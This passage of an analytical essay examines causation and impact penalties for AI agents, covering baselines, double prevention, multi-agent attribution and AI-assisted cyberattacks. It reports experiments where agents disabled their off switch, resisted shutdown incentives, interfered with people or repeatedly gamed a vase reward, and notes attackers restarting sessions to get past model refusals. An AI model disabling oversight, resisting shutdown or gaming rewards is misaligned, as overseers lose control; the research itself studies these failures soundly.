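| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that expected effects are enough to condemn contributions to collective harms. In one of Kagan's examples, a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. The same reasoning works for the server if an agent knows nothing about the others and treats every value of $p$ as equally likely. Its chance of being decisive is then

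$$126\int_0^1 p^5(1-p)^4\,dp = \frac{1}{10},$$

which is also its Shapley value.

Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that people often know more than this. Shops and suppliers have buffers and waste that absorb a single purchase, so a customer may have good reason to think the purchase is far from a threshold. Its expected effect can then be far smaller than the average effect. The server with $p = 0.95$ is such a case, since the chance of being decisive is less than a hundredth of an equal share.

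Julia Nefsky objects that some harms may have no threshold. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the current through each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, but no single press makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Kagan argues that some press must make a difference, because at some point a victim would describe the pain differently. Nefsky replies that the description can change even if the pain does not. She later argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference, as long as the outcome might still fail to occur partly because too few people act that way. Helping in this sense is close to production, but it excludes contributions that are already superfluous.

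An impact penalty could handle the torturers if it measured deviation in the current, because each press would then count as a thousandth of the total. If it measured only perceptible pain, it might count none of the presses. The but-for test can handle small contributions that simply add up, since each agent is penalized for its own part. It fails when the measured harm depends on a threshold that the other agents' contributions have already passed.

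### Combining low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output, though they call this a patch rather than a proof that nothing else can go wrong.

They also use this indifference to produce a large impact deliberately. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would not help, because deflecting an asteroid is a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein propose two AIs, Alice and Bob, which each supply one of the two coordinates needed to aim the laser. Alice is designed to consider only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks Bob's coordinate, so Alice can supply the correct one and still count as low-impact. The same is true of Bob, with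 the roles reversed. In fact both AIs are almost certain to be on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

This example has the opposite structure from the two robots and the vase. The deflection requires both AIs, so it passes the but-for test for each of them if we assume that the other is on. Whether a penalty applies depends on what the baseline assumes about the other agent:

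| | Other agent acts as it actually did | Other agent is off |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough (vase) | no penalty | full penalty |
| Both agents are needed (laser) | full penalty | no penalty |

If indifference works as it does for Alice and Bob, it would penalize both robots for the vase but would not penalize any harm that needs two agents. It would also not penalize the server crash, since one burst alone does nothing. Indifference still has some value, because an agent that ignores the others cannot rely on their help with a harmful plan. Alice and Bob's coordinates fit together only because the designers set their tasks that way.

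Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the design fails if the AIs can observe each other. Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while seeing that he was on, so her behaviour would probably become undefined. The method therefore cannot be used for teams of language-model agents that work by exchanging messages.

### Switching off the whole group

Parfit himself argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no difference by itself. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders, much as the Halpern-Pearl definition excludes superfluous events. In the vase example, the group is the two robots. In the server example, any five agents qualify, so there are 252 such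 groups, and nothing singles out one as the group that did the harm.

A designer can avoid choosing among these groups by using a baseline in which all copies of an agent are off. If the ten agents are copies of one program, the server stays up in this baseline, so the crash counts as the group's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world where nobody switched the AI on would work this way if a single signal started all the copies.

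The group baseline measures the total correctly, but it gives an individual copy little reason to behave better. If nine copies crash the server, the tenth receives the same penalty whether or not it joins in, even if the penalty is divided by ten. The baseline can influence behaviour only if training changes all the copies together, which is possible when they share one set of learned rules.

Even then, training may start slowly. If each of the ten copies contributes independently with probability 0.95, lowering that probability to 0.90 for all of them reduces the chance of a crash only from 0.9999 to 0.998, so small adjustments during training would bring almost no benefit. Lowering it to 0 would prevent the crash, but the training method would have to compare policies that far apart to detect the improvement.

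Each copy also has a reason to interfere with the others, because it is penalized for what they do. This could be useful if one copy stopped another from overloading the server, but it would be a nuisance if a user asked one copy to reorganize some files and another copy put them back.

The designer also has to decide which agents belong to the group. Suppose two developers each run six agents, and all twelve send bursts to the server. Switching off either developer's agents leaves six bursts, which are still enough to crash the server, so the crash depends on neither group. This is the same problem as with the two robots, but with developers in their place. A single baseline covering both developers' agents would solve it, but neither developer could impose that baseline on the other.

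A very large group causes a different difficulty. If millions of people rely on an assistant, switching off every copy at once would disrupt their work. An absolute deviation measure would then penalize each copy because the group prevented that disruption. A baseline that replaced only the harmful behaviour in all the copies would be more realistic, but the designer would have to identify that behaviour beforehand.

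### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Developers who run teams of language-model agents also need to know which agent to correct when the team fails. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose a but-for test for this. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. To test a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, they replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

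$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, they treat the earliest as the cause of the failure.

Adjusting later steps matters when two mistakes are each enough to ruin the task. Suppose one agent copies a wrong price at step 3, and another uses a wrong exchange rate at step 7. If we correct only the price or only the exchange rate, the final answer is still wrong, so a plain but-for test would find no decisive error. If we correct the price and everything after step 3, the answer is right, so the wrong price is decisive. Correcting step 7 and everything after it leaves the wrong price in place, so the wrong exchange rate is not decisive. The definition thus identifies a decisive error where the but-for test finds none, but it attributes the whole failure to the agent that made the first mistake, even if both mistakes were equally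 bad.

Zhang and colleagues assembled 184 failures from 127 systems and asked three experts to identify the responsible agent and step in each. The experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the work and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. They settled uncertain cases by discussion, so the reference answers record a consensus rather than the result of rerunning each task with the mistake corrected.

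The researchers then tested whether language models could reach the same answers. Models given the whole record at once identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. Going through the record one step at a time worked better for finding the exact step, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as the records grew longer, and models almost never found the exact step in records of 93 to 130 steps.

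These results come from GPT-4o, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better. Much stronger models now exist, so the percentages are a poor guide to what automated attribution can achieve today. The experts' uncertainty is a more lasting problem, because a better model cannot remove disagreement about which of several mistakes matters most.

Across many runs of the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they were frequently wrong about single runs. This could be enough to decide which agent to retrain. But penalizing a particular action requires attributing the error correctly in that run, and frequent misattribution would punish agents for other agents' mistakes.

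### Interchangeable models in cyberattacks

Substitutes can make an individual contribution hard to measure, as the supply of AI tools for cyberattacks in autumn 2026 shows. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

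The frameworks also have substitutes. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency named six of them and remarked that "different tools come and go". The company ThreatBook discontinued its tool CyberStrikeAI because attackers had abused it, but independent copies remained accessible (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It to Automate Attacks*, 2026). Neither Johnson nor Martin describes an attacker who switched models after a refusal, but switching is probably easy with so many alternatives.

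Suppose an attacker uses one model to break into a company and could have used any of five others just as well. The other models are preempted backups, so the break-in does not depend on the model the attacker used. If each of the six developers measured impact by counterfactual dependence, each could conclude that its model had made no difference to the attacks it carried out. The production test would attribute each break-in to the model that wrote and ran the attack.

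The degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical situations we allow. In Chockler and Halpern's discussion of Suzy and Billy, Suzy's degree is 1 if we may suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses, and $1/2$ if we reject that as unreasonable and must suppose instead that he does not throw. Similarly, the model in the break-in has a degree of 1 if we may hold fixed that the attacker used none of the other five models, and $1/6$ if we must suppose that all five were unavailable.

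The measured effect would be larger against a baseline without any of the models, but still smaller than the whole harm. The agency found that the attacks exploited known weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Without the tools, some break-ins would probably not have happened, while others would have happened later and cost the attacker more.

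One session of a model can also substitute for another. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who says that attackers can start a new session and try again when a model's safeguards stop them. If one session refuses and the next complies, the refusal may only delay the attack. A developer who compares one session with a noop would then find that compliance made little difference. Comparing it with a case where the model refuses in every session would show how much the attacker relied on the model.

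## Omissions, double prevention and disabled safeguards

In cases of preemption and overdetermination, an agent's act produces a harm that does not depend on it. When an agent removes a safeguard, the resulting harm can depend on the agent's act even though something else produces it.

Hall's main example of double prevention is the escort pilot. Suzy is flying a bomber towards an enemy target, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from Suzy, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have evaded him and shot her down. Suzy never notices the fight, which has no effect on her plane, and she bombs the target. The bombing therefore depends on Billy's shot, even though no physical process runs from his guns to her bombs.

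### Switching off a smoke alarm

Suppose a software agent manages the lights and alarms in a house. The smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, so the agent switches it off. That night a phone charger, which the agent does not control, overheats and sets fire to the kitchen. The alarm would have woken the occupants in time to put the fire out. Without it, they wake later and escape, but the fire destroys the kitchen.

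The loss passes the but-for test, since the kitchen would have survived if the agent had left the alarm on. Hall's analysis of production gives the opposite result. Once the curtains catch fire, the flames, the curtains, the cupboards and the air would be enough to destroy the kitchen if nothing else happened, so the agent's act is not needed. The blueprint is the same fire in a house that never had an alarm, and it includes no agent. A penalty for damage the agent produced would therefore be zero for the loss of the kitchen. It might still cover the alarm's changed setting, but only as it would cover a lamp the agent had switched off.

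The initial inaction baseline includes a working alarm, so the agent receives a penalty once the kitchen has burned. The stepwise inaction baseline needs rollouts to register the loss, because the kitchen is still intact when the agent switches the alarm off. The size of the penalty then depends on how likely a fire is and how far ahead the software looks. Suppose the penalty for losing the kitchen is 100, and each night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that only the alarm would stop. An undiscounted rollout of one night gives an expected penalty of 0.1. Over a year with the alarm off, the chance of at least one such fire is

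$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 0.31,$$

so the expected penalty is about 31. Most safeguards protect against rare events, and a short rollout makes them look almost worthless.

### Triggers and other removed barriers

Much ordinary causation has the same structure as Billy's role in the bombing, which is a reason to count him as a cause. Schaffer, in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, retells Schaffer's example of a gun. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the spring uncoils, and a striker hits the cartridge. The trigger only removes what was holding the spring; it does not push the striker. Similarly, a bullet in the heart kills by stopping the heart from protecting the brain against a lack of oxygen, and a muscle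 contracts when calcium stops a protein from blocking the contraction.

Hall's test does not count pulling a gun's trigger as a producer of the shot, because the coiled spring, the striker and the cartridge would have been enough to fire the gun if nothing had been holding the spring. A penalty for production alone would therefore treat an agent that shoots somebody much like one that switches off a smoke alarm.

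Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, accepts that prevention and omission are not, strictly speaking, causation. He calls them "quasi-causation" and defines them by the causation that would have taken place otherwise. An omission quasi-causes an outcome if something else caused the outcome and the missing act would have prevented it by interfering with that process. Even holding someone's head under water is quasi-causation, because it kills by keeping oxygen away.

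Dowe gives two reasons why people nevertheless call such acts causes. They often cannot tell whether a sequence of events includes a prevention, and quasi-causation serves nearly the same practical purposes as causation. It can be a means to an end, explain what happened and perhaps determine who is morally responsible. He thinks the distinction matters only in metaphysics.

This answer to Schaffer is consistent, but it gives a designer little reason to penalize production alone. If quasi-causation matters just as much in practice, an agent should receive the same penalty whether it caused or quasi-caused a drowning. To detect quasi-causation, the software would also have to predict what would have happened otherwise, which measuring production seemed to make unnecessary.

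Skow argues that some double prevention is causation and some is not. Skow counts pulling the trigger as causation because the sear has been holding back the spring since the gun was cocked, so pulling the trigger interrupts a prevention already under way. Skow does not count Billy's shooting down the enemy pilot, because the pilot had not begun to hinder Suzy and Billy only blocked a prevention that had yet to start.

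The distinction also fits other cases. If two pillars lean against each other, shoving one away causes the other to fall. But if April rain keeps a forest from burning before lightning ignites it in June, the rain does not cause the June fire. The distinction also limits Hall's objection that double prevention would require action at a distance. Something already holding a process back seems to need a local connection to it, whereas something that might hold it back later can be anywhere. Skow admits that this is not a proof.

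Disconnecting a patient's life support is a harder case. It interrupts a prevention, so on Skow's account it causes the death, although many people think of it as letting the patient die. Skow suggests that it may still be morally equivalent to letting the patient die if it only returns them to the condition they would have been in without the machine, and leaving them in that condition would have been permissible.

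By this standard, an agent that unplugs a freezer full of vaccines causes them to spoil, because the freezer was already keeping them cold. The agent that switched off the smoke alarm did not cause the loss of the kitchen, because there was not yet a fire for the alarm to detect. A penalty based on Skow's distinction would cover disabling a firewall that is blocking attacks, but it would miss the disabling of most safeguards that stand idle until they are needed, such as alarms, backup copies and spare pumps.

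### What people call a cause

Psychologists have tested whether people count double preventers as causes. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) gave each of 64 participants one of two stories. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on it, and the music plays. In the other, Doug orders pens through an office system. Eunice presses a button that would normally cancel his order, but Frank has disabled cancellations, and the pens arrive. Participants rated how appropriate it was to say that each person caused the outcome, on a scale from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate).

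On average, participants rated double preventers such as Carol and Frank only a little below producers such as Alice and Doug. The producer's rating was significantly higher when both acted by accident, but the two ratings did not reliably differ when both acted deliberately. Lombrozo's explanation is that people who have a goal would usually find another way to reach it, so the physical route matters less.

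A second experiment compared deliberate acts with nervous slips, in which the characters wanted the outcome but brought it about by losing their grip or their balance. A third replaced the people with chemicals in shrimp and in wood coatings.

| Stories | Participants | Producer | Double preventer | Would-be preventer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, deliberate or accidental | 64 | 5.08 | 4.66 | 1.41 |
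| People, deliberate | 239 in this row and the next | 4.94 | 4.59 | 1.68 |
| People, nervous slips | | 4.75 | 3.88 | 1.78 |
| Chemicals | 192 | 5.43 | 3.96 | 1.44 |

The slips lowered the double preventer's rating much more than the producer's, although the wider gap between the two ratings came mainly from the pen story. In the chemical cases, participants rated the double preventer higher when the outcome was its function than when it was a side effect. People don't blame chemicals, so moral judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

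Earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Lombrozo describes a 2005 experiment by Walsh and Sloman in which two people try to remove a barrier so that a marble can hit a coin. One of them succeeds, and the coin lands heads. Most participants said that neither person caused this. In a 2009 study by Chang, somebody removes a barrier in front of a train, which then knocks over a house of cards. Participants rated that person above 6 on average on a 7-point scale. The two studies differed both in the questions asked and in the structure of the stories. In Walsh and Sloman's story, a second person was about to remove the barrier anyway, so the outcome did not depend on the first person alone. Their result is therefore weak evidence about dependence without production.

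Henne and O'Neill (2022) describe a case in which Mike accidentally knocks a bottle. Jack is about to catch it, but Peter accidentally bumps into him, so Jack misses it and it spills. Philosophers and other people tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not.

The order of events also affects people's causal judgements. In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne reanalysed experiments by Thanawala and Erb about a scenario in which Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner. Participants rated Clara as more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, but rated Anna higher when Anna or Brad acted last.

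Quillien and colleagues explain this without a second concept of causation. They suggest that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and more readily imagine changes to recent events. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings. *Revisiting Causal Pluralism*, which reports two experiments with 400 and 450 participants, also challenges Lombrozo's account. Intention raised the ratings of producers as well as double preventers, and participants seemed to think that a process connected the double preventer to the outcome.

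These results suggest that people would be more willing to call the agent a cause of the fire damage if it switched off the alarm during the fire, or to let the kitchen burn, than if it did so weeks earlier to stop the noise. A penalty based on such judgements would be smallest when an agent disabled a safeguard long before anyone needed it. That would be a poor incentive, because disabling the alarm earlier leaves the house unprotected for longer.

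### Omissions and the noop

A household robot could also leave the alarm on and do nothing about the burning charger, even with a fire extinguisher within reach. On Hall's account, the robot does not produce the damage, because an absence cannot produce anything. The damage does depend on the omission, since the kitchen would have survived if the robot had used the extinguisher. But an inaction baseline compares the robot's behavior with doing nothing, not with using the extinguisher.

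Krakovna and colleagues write $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing in a deterministic environment. If the robot takes the noop at step $t$, then $I(s_t)$ is both the actual next state and the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is

$$d(I(s_t); I(s_t)) = 0.$$

Under the initial inaction baseline, a robot that has done nothing since the start receives zero penalty at every step, however much damage follows and however easily the robot could have prevented it. If the robot started a kitchen fire, this baseline does penalize it for letting the kitchen burn.

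The choice of noop can lead to different penalties for two behaviors that most people would judge alike. If an agent's duties include replacing the alarm's battery, it can disable the alarm by switching it off or by letting the battery run down. With full rollouts, it receives a penalty only for switching the alarm off.

In a comment on Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether impact measures could distinguish killing someone through inaction from other kinds of inaction. Krakovna replied that they do not, and compared an idle agent with one that nobody had deployed. She suspected that the intuition that these cases differ came partly from the word "killing", and asked whether Shimi's question would remain if the case were described as someone dying while the agent does nothing.

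This reply is reasonable for a bystander, but if people rely on the agent, being idle differs from never having been deployed. Suppose a hotel dismisses its night watchman because an agent now monitors the cameras. The agent sees a fire and does nothing, and a guest dies. If the baseline is an idle agent, the watchman is still gone and the guest still dies. If nobody had deployed the agent, the watchman would have raised the alarm. One can therefore object to the agent's conduct without calling it "killing", because deploying the agent removed a safeguard.

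Shimi also suggested comparing the possible next states with the current one, so that a death would count as a larger change than pressing the brake. Turner answered that this gives an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. In the current state the agent can stay on, so letting somebody switch it off would count as a large loss of attainable reward.

### Too many absences

A designer who wants to penalize failures to help has to decide which failures count. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, the gardener's failure to water it passes the but-for test, but so does the failure of everyone else who could have. Dowe lists cases that people judge differently despite their similar structure. Failing to report what one knew about a terrorist attack sounds like a cause of the attack, while failing to fly to the Antarctic to save penguins from a shark does not sound like a cause of their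 deaths.

Penalizing each omission separately can also overstate what an agent could have done. Suppose 100 plants in different rooms are about to die, and a robot has time to save only one. Each plant would have survived if the robot had gone to its room. By the but-for test, an idle robot is responsible for 100 deaths and a robot that saves one plant is still responsible for 99, although no choice could have prevented more than one. Comparing the robot's choice with the best available one would correct the overcount, but the designer would have to say which outcomes are best, and an impact penalty is supposed to make that unnecessary.

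Philosophers have tried to limit which omissions count as causes by asking what is normal. *Absence and Abnormality* describes a proposal by McGrath, who counts an absence as a cause only if the missing event would have been a normal preventer of the outcome. This includes the gardener's failure but excludes a stranger's. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that double-prevention mechanisms are counterexamples to two influential versions of the normality approach. The muscle example suggests why, since nothing abnormal happens when calcium removes the block and the muscle contracts. Beckers and colleagues instead judge failures to help against a default level of well-being.

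Exempting every omission from an impact penalty is crude, but it helps the penalty serve its purpose of keeping an agent's impact low, because an agent penalized for every harm it failed to prevent would have a reason to intervene everywhere.

### The off switch

An off switch is a safeguard against the agent itself. Disabling it is double prevention, because it prevents a shutdown that would have prevented the agent from reaching its goal. The table gives the full results of the early off-switch experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, in a grid world that Turner and colleagues designed.

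| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | left the switch alone | left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, truncated | left the switch alone | disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability, absolute | left the switch alone | left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, truncated | left the switch alone | disabled the switch |
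| Attainable utility, absolute | left the switch alone | left the switch alone |

The results are averages over 20 training runs. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

The fault lay in the deviation measure. Suppose an auxiliary reward function would give the agent 10 if it stays on and 0 if it shuts down. The agent shuts down in the baseline and stays on in the actual world, so the two forms of attainable utility give

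$$\max(0,\, 0 - 10) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |0 - 10| = 10.$$

Comparison with the baseline shows that the agent's survival depends on its disabling the switch, but the truncated measure ignores this dependence. The unreachability measure penalizes disabling the switch for a different reason. The agent can no longer reach the baseline state, in which it is off, so it receives the maximum penalty.

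This evidence comes from one tiny environment, and the result depends on how shutdown works. The pattern did not appear in another grid world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also had no results for the stepwise baseline in the first grid world, because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment.

The same reasoning applies to other safeguards that limit an agent, such as a spending cap or a check on its permissions. Removing them gives the agent more options, so a truncated measure can miss the removal. The measure can still detect the disabled smoke alarm, because a burned kitchen leaves the agent with fewer options.

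### Two disabled safeguards

But-for tests also fail when two safeguards are disabled and the loss of either would have been enough for the harm. Suppose a warehouse's sprinklers work only if a detector senses the fire and a pump supplies the water. One agent switches off the detector to stop false alarms, another switches off the pump to save electricity, and a fire then destroys the warehouse. As with the two robots that hit a vase together, neither act passes the but-for test, although each is part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. On a production account, both robots are causes but neither of these agents is, because the fire produces the damage.

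If a single agent disables both safeguards, the initial inaction baseline restores both, and the agent is penalized. If two agents disable one each, each agent's baseline keeps the other's act, so neither is penalized. Under the stepwise baseline with full rollouts, the penalties depend on what the software can predict. Suppose one agent switches off the detector before the other switches off the pump. If the software predicts the second act, the warehouse burns in both rollouts and the first agent receives no penalty. Otherwise, the first agent is penalized for the loss of the whole warehouse. The second agent is not penalized in either case, because the sprinklers have already stopped working.

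When a second threat would have disabled the safeguard anyway, the outcome can also neither depend on the act that disabled it nor be produced by that act. In Hall's variant, a bomb under the enemy pilot's seat would have gone off seconds after Billy fired. Taylor (2005), in *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation*, argues that this combination of preemption and double prevention is a serious problem for Hall's theory, and prefers a modified version of Schaffer's single account. The combination is also a problem for a designer who hopes to cover every case by adding a production penalty to a but-for penalty, because both terms would be zero for each of the two agents in the warehouse.

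## Whether preventing an outcome counts as impact

Disabling a sprinkler stops something from happening, and so does catching a falling vase. Dowe gives an exact definition of prevention. An act $A$ prevents an outcome $B$ if $A$ happens, $B$ does not, and some process is under way such that

- $A$ physically interacts with that process, and
- the process would have caused $B$ if $A$ had not happened.

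In Dowe's example, someone prevents a terrorist attack by blowing up the terrorists' van. Similarly, a robot touches a vase when lifting it off a conveyor belt that would otherwise have carried it over the edge.

On Hall's account, the robot produces the vase's new position, while the absence of a breakage depends on the robot but is not produced by it. A penalty based on dependence therefore applies to saving the vase. A penalty based on production applies only to the movements, and would be the same for carrying any similar object the same distance.

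If impact is defined by counterfactual dependence, the penalty for preventing an outcome varies with the deviation measure. In the room with two vases, suppose the shelf is about to smash the left one and the robot steadies the shelf. The robot can now reach all eight states, compared with four from the baseline, where the left vase is broken. Truncated relative reachability does not count this gain, so the penalty is 0. The absolute form does count it and gives $4/8 = 0.5$, the same penalty as for smashing a vase that nothing threatened.

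Definitions written for software agents can count prevention too. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with pricing the risks of agents' actions, says that an action has side effects if it changes the probabilities for some external record, such as a ledger, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot reverse the change freely and at once. By this definition, stopping a payment that was about to go out can have side effects, just as making one can.

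### Taking a person's food off the belt

An agent interferes when it prevents events only to keep the world near the baseline. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define the incentive to interfere by setting the task reward to zero. If some policy then scores higher than doing nothing, the penalty or bonus alone gives the agent a reason to intervene.

They illustrate this with a world that changes irreversibly from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ unless the agent stops it. We can think of $x_0$ as a dish of sushi on a belt and $x_1$ as the same dish after a customer has eaten it. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that the agent's next task is to reach $x_0$ or $x_1$. An agent that stops the change can still do either task, though reaching $x_1$ takes an extra step. With a bonus for future tasks and no baseline, stopping the change pays if

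$$F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1).$$

If the two tasks are equally likely, this holds for every positive $\gamma$.

The sushi experiment by Krakovna and colleagues tested for the same incentive in early impact penalties. The belt moved one square after each action, and the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes using tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 means leaving the dish alone and 0 means taking it.

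Agents without a penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0, so these penalties caused a fault that agents without a penalty mostly lacked. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1. Unreachability didn't lower the score even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid world.

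Two other experiments support the result. Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility with a starting-state baseline led an agent to block a pallet that was moving toward a person. In a later version of the sushi world, taking the dish made the agent's route longer. Agents with the future-task bonus and no baseline still took it once per episode on average, while agents with a baseline never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

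In all these worlds, the agent's task gave it no reason to want the dish or block the pallet. The experiments therefore show that an inaction baseline does not create a motive to obstruct people, but not that the penalty would deter an agent whose task gave it one, such as earning points for collecting sushi.

### Putting a rescued vase back

In the experiment with the vase on a conveyor belt, each episode lasted 20 steps, and moving did not reduce the reward. Agents without a penalty nearly always left the vase safe, scoring 0.98. Agents with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline did the same with every deviation measure. The table gives the results for the initial inaction baseline. "Discounted" measures count a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there.

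| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | put the vase back | left it safe |
| Relative reachability, truncated | put the vase back | left it safe |
| Relative reachability, absolute | put the vase back | put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, truncated | mixed results | not tested |
| Attainable utility, absolute | put the vase back | not tested |

The two measures under which the agent left the vase safe do not penalize the rescue. The agent could still break the vase later, so it had lost no options and had no penalty to offset. Discounting introduces a penalty, because breaking a rescued vase takes a few extra steps. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed results for truncated attainable utility to training that had not converged.

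A smaller penalty would not have solved the problem. Once the agent had its reward, it lost nothing by returning the vase, so even a tiny penalty for each further step with the vase intact was enough to make it do so. The learning method was not the cause either. Turner and colleagues gave their agents perfect models of a similar world and let them plan ahead, and the agents with the initial inaction baseline also put the vase back.

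Krakovna has since become less keen on this test. She told AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. The designers stopped this by making it impossible to remove a vase that had been put back. She now thinks the reward was badly designed, because the agent received it for removing the vase and not for the vase being intact.

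### When undoing an effect is wanted

A designer may also want the agent to offset its own effects. In the shopping example from the paper on future tasks, the agent should close the front door behind it, which undoes its own act of opening it and keeps the wind from breaking the vase. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, just as it gives no reason to stop at the red light. The initial inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, because the vase is whole in the comparison world.

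| Baseline | Take the customer's dish? | Put the rescued vase back? | Close the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | no | no | yes |
| Starting-state | gives a reason to | gives no reason to | gives a reason to |
| Initial inaction | gives no reason to | gives a reason to, under most measures | gives a reason to |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | gives no reason to | gives no reason to | gives no reason to |

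Each baseline gives the wrong result in one column. Replacing dependence with production would not distinguish the vase from the door. The vase's safety and the draught in the hall both depend on the agent, and the agent produces both the vase's new position and the open door. The two cases differ because the agent's task was to save the vase, whereas it opened the door only to reach the shop. Lindner and colleagues generalize this into the rule that an agent should be free to undo what was instrumental to its task, but not the consequences of completing it. Designing a penalty that follows this rule requires knowing what the task was for.

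### Leaving the effects of the task to the reward

Krakovna proposes keeping the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent at every step while the task remains done. This relies on the task reward to specify which results belong to the task. In a post published under the name Vika, she argues that designers cannot be expected to list everything an agent should not do, but that specifying these results is part of saying what it should do.

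To keep the agent from breaking the rescued vase, this reward has to exceed the penalty. If the rescued vase is a deviation of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 10, the penalty is 5 at every step while the vase is whole. A reward of 1 per step would be too small, but a reward of 6 would leave a net gain of 1 per step.

The size of the reward also affects how far the agent would ignore other side effects, which is what Lindner and colleagues fear. With a reward of 6, the agent would accept further damage to keep the vase whole only if that damage added less than 1 per step to the penalty. With a reward of 20, it would accept any damage, because relative reachability never exceeds 1 and so the penalty never exceeds 10. A designer can avoid this by setting the reward just above the penalty, but has to know the penalty in advance, which is realistic in a grid world and much less so in a factory.

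The same precaution weakens but does not remove the agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, staying on is worth 100 to the agent when the reward is 6 and 1,500 when the reward is 20.

The objection that many tasks have no finished state is harder to answer. The reward for running a chemical plant comes from continuous production, so there is no single result to protect. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, raised a related difficulty about tasks that do finish. Suppose an agent develops a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not have done if the agent had stayed idle. The agent might find a way to complete the task as specified while making the cure useless. To prevent this through the reward, the designer would have to specify all the benefits the cure was supposed to bring. Krakovna agreed that this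 is difficult and said she did not know what the right baseline was.

Her proposal therefore suits tasks with a result that somebody can name and check, such as an unbroken vase. It works less well for making general-purpose tools and medicines, whose value lies mostly in what people later do with them.

### Obstructing people and averting disasters

The case for penalizing prevention is that obstructing people can do serious harm with very little physical change. Suppose a robot locks the door of a polling station on election day and a thousand people fail to vote. A pure production measure counts the turn of the key but leaves out the missing votes because they are absences. It therefore penalizes the robot about as much as if it had locked an empty shed.

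The result is serious because a thousand people would otherwise have voted, and this is a fact about dependence. A defender of production could describe the result by what happened rather than what was prevented, as a thousand people standing in the street, but that is not much of a change in itself.

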